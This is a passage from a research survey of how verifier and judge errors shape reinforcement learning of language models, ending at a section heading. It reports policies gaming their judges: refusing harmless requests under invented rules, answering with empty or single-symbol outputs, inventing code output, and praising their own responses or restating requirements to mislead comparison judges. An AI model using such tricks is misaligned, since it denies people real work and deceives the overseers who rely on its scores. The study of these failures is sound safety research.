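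Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria. If g_U is the ideal update and g_R the one that the rubric produces, the difference between them is bounded by the total weight of the unlisted criteria, ‖w_I‖₁:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

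Each missing criterion added to the rubric lowers this bound. This assumes that the judge's verdicts are right and that the new criteria belong on the true list, which in practice depends on o3-mini.

Model-written rubrics can match human ones if the model has expert material to work from. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench questions using different sources of reward. Policies trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Training on a judge's score without a rubric resulted in 23.9%.

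Warnings about likely mistakes were less useful. Removing the model-written ones left the score at 37.2%, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that predicting a policy's failures takes human experience. Inconsistent wording may be another problem. In the bicarbonate rubric, a criterion with a weight of −1 is met when the response fails to mention the risk of overcorrection. In a chemistry rubric from the same project, a criterion with the same weight is met when the response avoids a false assumption. A judge that applied both literally would penalise the chemistry response for being right. Making both weights positive would fix this, but it would also reward the medical response for leaving out the risk.

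Other comparisons find that model-written rubrics omit much of what people consider important. In *RubricBench* (2026), they recovered at most 53.8% of the human criteria, and the best method started from general criteria that people had chosen. In one example, the request could not be fully met. The human rubric required the response to admit this, but the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries instead, which reversed the verdict. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written medical rubrics lack the detailed clinical criteria of human ones.

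More elaborate methods of generating rubrics can improve training. On a writing benchmark, *Writer-R1* (2026) found a small benefit from rubrics that a model built in separate stages, but none from rubrics that it wrote in a single call. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also improved training, by comparing rival rubrics for each question on synthetic pairs of responses. However, each round adds computation, and the comparing model may misjudge responses that it can't check, such as complex code.

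*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that builds rubrics using example responses from a strong and a weak model. The pipeline writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates the two groups of responses. It then generates deliberately bad responses and others designed to meet every criterion, and turns any faults that a reviewing model finds into new criteria. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Each criterion must test only one requirement, which should leave less room for partial matches.

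The resulting rubrics ranked responses somewhat like expert rubrics did, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on the rival's rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues did not train a model on expert rubrics for comparison. They recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

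Human-written examples can also correct a rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes rubrics for sections of research papers that at first scored a model's text above expert writing. The rubrics were long checklists of content, which rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper. A second model revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using cases in which the expert text had scored lower, and by the fourth round the expert text scored higher. Its own instructions were to look for real differences in quality, but rubrics that favour expert text could still be rewarding superficial signs of human authorship.

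## How a verifier's errors change what the policy learns

In Scale AI's experiments on medical rubrics, the weak judge agreed with medical experts almost as often as the strong judge did, but it trained a clearly worse policy. A verifier's error rate therefore explains only part of what the policy learns. What it learns also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern and whether the policy ever produces outputs that fit that pattern.

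### Random errors

The simplest verifier to analyse makes mistakes that depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Let r* be the reward that an attempt deserves (1 if it is correct, 0 if it is wrong), and let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the false-positive and false-negative rates. A correct attempt then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong attempt earns it with probability ρ⁺. Gupta and Joshi combine the two cases in one formula for the expected reward:

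$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the policy solves a share s of its attempts at a task, the expected group mean is ρ⁺ + Js. GRPO subtracts this mean from every reward, which leaves J(r* − s). A perfect verifier would leave r* − s, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the error rates given earlier yield J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896 for the rule-based checker and J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502 for the language-model verifier.

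GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantage of a correct attempt and that of a wrong one is then J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = ρ⁺ + Js is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. Applied to the two verifiers, the formula gives these gaps:

| Verifier | J | Gap when the policy solves 50% of attempts | Gap when it solves 5% |
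|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Language-model verifier | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.05 |

On the easier task, the language-model verifier gives about half the signal of a perfect one, as expected from its J. On the harder task it gives less than a quarter, because false positives raise the standard deviation when true successes are rare. This may help explain why false positives reduce accuracy more than false negatives at the same J. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with artificial noise on Python problems, accuracy reached 20.8% without noise. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

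Rad and colleagues also derive how the probability of a wrong answer, w, changes over training, where η is the learning rate:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

If J is positive, w falls towards zero. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows learning without changing what the policy eventually learns. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps. The experiments on Python problems showed the predicted switch at J = 0.

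The derivation assumes that updates are small, that results are averaged over many attempts, and that the policy sometimes finds a correct answer. It also assumes enough training time and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training runs don't always match its predictions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowered J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, where J was 0.4.

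The assumption least likely to hold for a real verifier is that its chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A language model verifier that accepts a third of wrong answers probably accepts some kinds much more often than others, and a policy can learn to produce those kinds.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A systematic error depends on the task or on some feature of the response. The policy can't trigger all such errors. A wrong reference answer, for example, is fixed in the dataset, and no general behaviour earns reward from it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

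An exploitable error is a false positive triggered by something the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such errors with random ones. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. For each 500-step run, they built one kind of error into a checker that had the exact answer to every problem. The table shows the share of new problems that the trained models solved.

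| Error built into the checker | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
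| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%, so the "python" error removed most of the ability they had. The two random errors both give J = 0.5 and did much less harm, although OLMo still lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected correct answers at random. This loss is consistent with the formula, since a policy that learns more slowly may not catch up within a fixed number of steps.

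The policies avoided systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

The two trigger words led to different results because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model started with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, the checker accepted everything, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model began writing code and inventing its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Training rewarded the invented results and discouraged ordinary arithmetic.

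Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. A negative value means these responses are worse than average. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of responses before training. Rewarding this phrase made the model repeat the instructions endlessly, and the model's true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. That model stopped using the phrase and reached a true reward of 0.89.

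The reliability of an error matters as well as its frequency. When the "python" error applied only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error, and learning was almost normal. This is probably because a wrong response with a 50% chance of acceptance beats the group average only while the policy solves fewer than half of its problems. As correct answers become more common, exploiting the error earns less reward than trying to solve the problem.

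Egashira and colleagues also tried using the exact checker on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten undid most of the damage from errors that had only stopped the policy improving. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and it avoided collapse only when the exact checker was used on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the exact checker. This remedy requires a trusted checker that is practical to run regularly, which many tasks lack.

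Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, likewise conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few policies exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern when they checked their results with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they tested it on the same arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect agent training.

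### Exposure: which flaw the policy finds first

Egashira and colleagues also trained a small instruction-tuned Qwen model. It never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker didn't harm it. Whether a flaw is dangerous therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. They multiply how often the starting policy produces a pattern, p̂, by how often the verifier wrongly accepts it, FPR. With N attempts per training step, this product gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded attempts:

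$$\text{exposure per step} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Researchers tested seven language models as judges of mathematics answers. Each judge received a reference answer and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. In place of the policy's answer, they submitted 14 kinds of worthless response, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", and a claim that advanced analysis had shown the answer to be correct. They recorded how often each judge accepted each one on 471 problems.

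The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never produced any of the 14 patterns by itself; only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched one. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, a step of 256 attempts would have contained fewer than 0.03 rewarded cases on average. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples with each pattern. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge.

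In one run, the starting policy claimed advanced analysis in 2.13% of its attempts, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. A pattern's exposure is the expected number of attempts per step that use it and are rewarded. With 256 attempts per step, the exposure of this claim was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The judge accepted a second pattern, asserting that known theorems proved the answer, 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of attempts, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90, or about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of advanced analysis first, with a clear rise at step 60. That claim had the higher exposure, although the judge's false-positive rate was higher for the appeal to theorems.

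Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs with a seeded policy and in none of the three with an unseeded policy. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge most often accepted came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy most often produced came first in only 2. Six further runs used pairs of patterns that exposure and one of these simpler measures ranked differently, and in all six the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

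A judge's false-positive rates are still useful by themselves. Across all patterns in the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure distinguished the patterns the policy exploited from those it did not with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Exposure is mainly useful for identifying which of several dangerous flaws the policy will find first.

Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. In the main runs, exploitation started after about 280 steps divided by the exposure per step, or around 80 steps for the claim of advanced analysis. It started somewhat earlier in the six further runs, but always within the range the researchers had recorded beforehand.

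Patching the flaw with the highest exposure may only redirect the policy. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had come first in an earlier run, the policy exploited another pattern in both of their two runs, with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. A second pattern may also replace the first without a patch. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then gain an advantage. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300.

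These experiments used one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that the researchers had deliberately taught. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. A larger model may develop patterns that nobody has listed, and the exposure of those patterns would be unknown.

### Why hard problems make exploitation more likely

Lyu and colleagues grouped problems by how many of eight attempts the original policy got right. The hard set contained problems it had solved once or twice, and the easy set contained those it had solved five to seven times. They ran 12 pairs of experiments, and the two experiments in each pair differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

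The advantage formula suggests why. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight. An accepted attempt is 1 − q above the mean, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7) when the variance calculation divides by seven. The advantage of an accepted attempt is therefore:

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 21% of attempts on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. A trick that the judge accepts then has an advantage of about 1.81 on a hard problem and 0.70 on an easy one, so the update reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problem.

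This calculation covers only the cases where the judge accepts the trick. When the judge rejects it, the policy receives a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, the advantage is approximately (FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)), so a trick is reinforced on average only if the judge accepts it more often than an average attempt. For the claim of advanced analysis, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, this gives about +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones, where an honest attempt has the higher expected advantage.

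The hard and easy sets came partly from different problem collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Still, developers often favour hard tasks because easy ones produce groups with no learning signal, and on hard tasks the policy gains more from any false positive.

Mistakes that a verifier repeats across tasks are also more harmful than isolated ones. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem, which kept the false-positive rate constant. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced the average share of rewarded responses that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, that share ended at about 16%, and accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

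A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem tends to make it more likely on others, while each rejection makes it less likely. A mistake that the checker accepts only once usually becomes less likely overall, because the checker rejects it on other problems. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why studies of verifier errors disagree. It also fits Zhang's finding that training on leaky tests did not amplify the tests' false positives.

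The increase to 16% was within the variation between runs. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs amplified the shared mistake, by 60 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker. The resulting policies differed in true accuracy by up to 38 points, depending on which errors the repair removed.

### Training with a known true reward

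Most studies of reward hacking have to estimate the true reward with another imperfect judge or a larger test suite. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute that reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. The policy must explain which features determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can list every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a given decision.

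The true reward is the F1 score of the features the explanation cites, with deductions for a wrong decision or excessive length. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on either this exact score or one of several faulty versions. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. The table shows its true reward after training, on rules it had not seen, with both figures given where there were two runs.

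| Reward used in training | Final true reward |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Score with 5% of features misread at random | 0.821 |
| Score with 15% of features misread at random | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Score with 30% of features misread at random | 0.641 |
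| Score based on rules with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Score with a language model reading the citations | 0.865 |

The second reward in the table is lenient because citing extra features never lowers it. In the first run with this reward, the proxy ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. One late example cited eight features when only three mattered. If it included all three, its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, so its true score was about 0.55 while the proxy gave it full marks.

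Checking only the decision failed in another way. The policy already stated the right decision in nearly every attempt, so in 137 of 150 steps all the attempts in a group earned the same reward and the policy received no learning signal. Its explanations got slightly worse over the run, while the proxy score stayed at a perfect 1.0 for most of it.

When the checker randomly misreads each feature 15% of the time, it misreads at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations. The final true reward was about as low as with the lenient proxy, so heavy random noise can do as much damage as exploitable errors. However, the noisy score stayed low during training, which was a sign of a problem, whereas the lenient proxy's score was nearly perfect.

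The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm. It only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a program decided whether those features were the right ones. The task was narrow and there was only one run, so the result gives little support for using judges to assess the overall quality of an answer.

In later runs with different software and models from two developers, the lenient proxy did worse than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, much smaller than the 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for the smaller loss.

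### Why accuracy on a fixed set is a weak guide

Developers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses, but a more accurate verifier can improve the trained policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, the small model that compares answers with a reference, was far more accurate than a widely used rule-based checker, yet using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

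Part of the reason is that most errors by rule-based checkers are false negatives. If these behave like random errors, correcting them mainly speeds up training. On a problem the policy solves half the time, replacing the rule-based checker that has J = 0.896 with a perfect one would increase the advantage gap only from 1.80 to 2.00.

A fixed collection may also lack the responses a policy learns to produce. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a version trained further as a verifier. On the policy's ordinary answers, half of them right, the trained verifier was 97.9% accurate and the original model 93.3%. But the trained verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

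An average error rate can be misleading even when it is measured on the relevant responses. Egashira and colleagues changed their tolerant arithmetic checker to accept near misses only above the correct value, or only below it. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers than the original but produced a worse policy, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction.

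Accuracy still helps to rule out very poor verifiers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two responses. It was 50.4% for the check of the decision alone, no better than chance, and 20.8% for the lenient proxy. Their test responses included deliberately padded explanations, the same exploit that the policy later learned.

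A verifier's error rate measured before training can also go out of date quickly. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every incorrect answer by about step 50, because the policy had learned to make only the mistakes the checker allowed.

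## Which learned verifiers get exploited in training

Egashira and colleagues built errors into an exact checker, and Lyu and colleagues taught a policy the patterns that their judges wrongly accepted. In ordinary training, nobody does either, so the policy has to discover any exploit by itself. Three studies trained policies against real learned verifiers while tracking a more trusted score. Their results seem to conflict on whether writing out reasoning before the verdict makes a verifier harder or easier to exploit.

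### Five verifiers on the same mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues did five runs training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. One run used only a rule-based checker. The other four used the hybrid design, in which a learned verifier checks only the answers that the rules reject.

Three of the learned verifiers were 1.5-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning: a general reasoning model, a version of it that the researchers fine-tuned for verification, and General-Verifier. The fourth was the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which gives its verdict directly. To create the fine-tuning data, the researchers had a stronger model attempt 1,000 problems, and GPT-4o labelled each attempt by comparing it with the reference answer. The model being fine-tuned then wrote several checks of each attempt, and the researchers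 kept about 20,000 checks whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's.

The table shows each combination's accuracy on a fixed set of responses. It also shows how often the learned model alone accepted a worthless or manipulative answer under the most successful of six kinds of attack. The last column is the policy's score on the 2024 AIME contest.

| Verifier used in training | Precision | Recall | Highest attack success | AIME 2024 |
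|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.995 | 0.935 | not tested | 15.3 |
| Rules, then the general reasoning model | 0.986 | 0.968 | 25.5% | 20.4 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned version | 0.983 | 0.973 | 35.0% | 17.8 |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 0.994 | 0.987 | 28.5% | 18.4 |
| Rules, then xVerify | 0.992 | 0.977 | 1.1% | 21.7 |

The fine-tuned verifier looked better than the original model before it was used in training. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision averaged 0.73 and its recall 0.62 across four datasets, compared with 0.68 and 0.49 for the original. During training, the policy learned to exploit it. GPT-4o, given the reference answers, scored responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Its scores closely matched the training reward until about step 450, when the reward jumped, GPT-4o's score fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy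 had begun to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text. The 17.8 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse.

The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On a second set of mathematics problems, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's score at about step 400, and the policy's best average over six benchmarks was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for a policy trained with rules alone. On general-science questions, the reward diverged at about step 200, and the policy scored 35.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, down from 36.4% before training.

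With xVerify, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was still at its highest at step 550. This is good evidence that the policy had not found an exploit by then. But step 550 is only about 100 steps after the fine-tuned verifier failed, and the researchers report a single run. They also used xVerify only after a rule-based check, so the experiment doesn't show how it would behave if it were the only source of reward.

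### Does written reasoning give the policy more to steer?

Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. The first is that a generative verifier writes a passage of text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that passage towards acceptance, whereas a discriminative verifier writes no such passage. They also suggest that a model trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones learns to ignore irrelevant features of the text, while a model trained to write whole explanations may learn misleading associations with style.

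The attack results only partly support this. The researchers tested 16 models on 471 problems with 13 kinds of attack. The highest success rate they highlight, 77.9%, was against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen model of the same size also writes its reasoning, but no attack in the same comparison succeeded against it more than 12.5% of the time, and the maximum for the 72-billion-parameter general model was 1.3%. Huang and colleagues describe all generative verifiers as highly vulnerable, but in their results, success rates varied widely among models that produce verdicts in the same way. Specialisation in mathematics seems to matter as much as written reasoning. Even at 72 billion parameters, the mathematics model accepted 12.0% of attacks on average, ten times the rate of the general model.

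These rates also depend on the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and generic opening phrases fooled a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 66.8% of the time on average. The rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

The untrained reasoning model also fits the explanation poorly. It writes its reasoning too, and it accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of cases, not far below the fine-tuned version's 29.5%, yet the policy did not exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the exploit, but this is probably not the full explanation, because the same starting policy did find one against the fine-tuned version. These rates are averages over a group of symbols, so they may hide a large difference between the two models on the one symbol that a policy happens to produce. In a similar pair of models, Lyu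 and colleagues found that further training as a verifier greatly raised acceptance of one lone symbol.

The prompts may also have contributed. The published prompt for untrained verifiers included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The prompt for trained verifiers included the original question but not this instruction. The fine-tuning examples were all checks of genuine attempts, so they gave the model no practice in rejecting nonsense. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effects of training data and instructions. A cleaner test would train the same models on the same labels, with and without reasoning.

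### A stronger judge as the standard

Liu and colleagues ran such a test on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer. They trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, the "gold" judge. Some of the small judges give a score directly, and others reason first. The researchers then used each small judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 117,000 requests that the judges had not seen. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out requests but was not used to train the policies.

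The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and policies exploited all of them. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell while the training reward kept rising. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the fall.

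This result weakens the idea that a verifier is safer if it writes nothing before its verdict. These judges wrote no reasoning for a policy to steer, but policies still found outputs that the judges overrated. The task differs from Huang's, though, because xVerify only has to decide whether two short answers are equivalent, while these judges score the overall quality of a response without an answer to compare it with.

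Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also approached the maximum training reward, but their scores from the gold judge rose too. These scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The reasoning judges had therefore succeeded on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

### What the highly rated policies had learned

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added text that made the refusal look like a finished and correct response. The gold judge accepted the invented rules and gave the refusals top scores.

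The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against manipulative outputs, because such outputs had appeared in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format, content and structure, and added rules aimed at this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). The strategy worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

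Training with a judge that compares responses in pairs led to a more general exploit. The reward was the share of comparisons a response won against the others in its group. The Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. It had learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other response for missing them. The policy also repeatedly praised its own response.

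The study includes no human ratings, so it doesn't measure how far response quality fell. But the gold judge's scores alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the reasoning judges, and the benchmark would have seemed to confirm it.

### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied the judge's training to find out why the gold judge's scores rose with some judges and fell with others. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed responses (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened to the policies.

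| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 8 billion, copied reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Policies exploited the judge severely |
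| 8 billion, copied reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the next two judges on average |
| 4 billion, copied reasoning at full length | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, copied reasoning at full length | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge that learned to reason only by reinforcement learning, without copying the gold judge's explanations, led to the same kind of exploitation as the judges without reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, leaving out the copying lowered agreement only from 85.9 to 85.1, but the policies trained with it also failed to earn high scores from the gold judge.

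Policies still learned to exploit a 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics instead of reasoning, even though it agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in training and when scoring the policy. Longer reasoning helped within the range tested, although a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was probably too weak to benefit fully. Policies trained with it reached a higher peak and declined less than those trained with the matching judge without reasoning, but they still got worse as training continued.

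Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential and that detailed supervision may be more valuable than final scores alone. A less flattering explanation for part of the result is that a judge that has copied the gold judge's reasoning has probably also copied some of its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit the copy may then also exploit the gold judge, whose scores rise. If the judge has different weaknesses, the policy learns tricks that don't work on the gold judge, and the gold judge's scores fall.

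This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also gave high scores to the deceptive outputs and played no part in training the judges. The reasoning judges may have rejected the simpler tricks, leaving only manipulation that works on many models. Both explanations fit the data. In either case, a high score from a second language model is weak evidence that training went well.

### A verifier that supplies the missing answer

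Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, also used mathematics problems with reference answers, but trained a much weaker policy, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, for 500 steps on 500 competition problems. They repeated the run with ten random seeds. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, saw the problem, the response and the reference answer, and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. A simple program also searched each response for the reference answer. If the judge accepted a response in which the program did not find the answer, it counted as a false positive.

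In five of the ten runs, the judge gave at least 200 false positives among 8,000 outputs (2.5%), which the researchers call a collapse. Some runs far exceeded this low threshold. In the worst run on a second dataset of easier problems, 5,629 of the 8,000 outputs were false positives. Over both datasets, 88% of all false positives were empty responses, which the policy had learned to produce.

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case in another study, where 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to the same generic opening phrase. Omitting the judge's written reasoning did not make it safer, as in the experiments with open-ended requests. Li and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter policy with the same 30-billion-parameter judge. Its three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none reached the threshold. This policy solved more problems and relied less on the judge's mistakes,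 but it still exploited some of them.

Li and colleagues next replaced the judge with General-Verifier, which reasons before its verdict, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. All five runs collapsed, with false positives making up about half of all outputs. When a response broke off early or contained no answer, the verifier produced an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted the response as if the policy had given that answer, so a response could pass without any misleading phrase.

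Tests before training gave little warning of this. Li and colleagues had used general-purpose models to generate hundreds of short strings that can make a judge accept an otherwise worthless response, then measured the share of problems on which at least one string worked. For General-Verifier, which failed in every run, this share was at most 3.8% on four datasets. For Omni-Judge, another specialised verifier, it was above 96% on three of the four. Yet when Omni-Judge provided the reward, the small policy did not exploit it, because the policy never produced the patterns that Omni-Judge accepts. This fits the earlier finding that a flaw matters only if the policy has enough exposure to it.

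General-Verifier worked well for Huang and colleagues, whose policy scored higher with it than with rules alone. Their policy had 14 times as many parameters as Li and colleagues' policy and could earn many rewards by answering correctly. Huang and colleagues also gave trained verifiers only the extracted final answer from each response, while Li and colleagues describe General-Verifier scoring truncated solutions, which it could complete itself. Huang's setup applied rules first, but this probably explains less of the difference, since the rules would have rejected an unfinished response and passed it on to General-Verifier anyway.

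### Hardening a judge with examples of its failures

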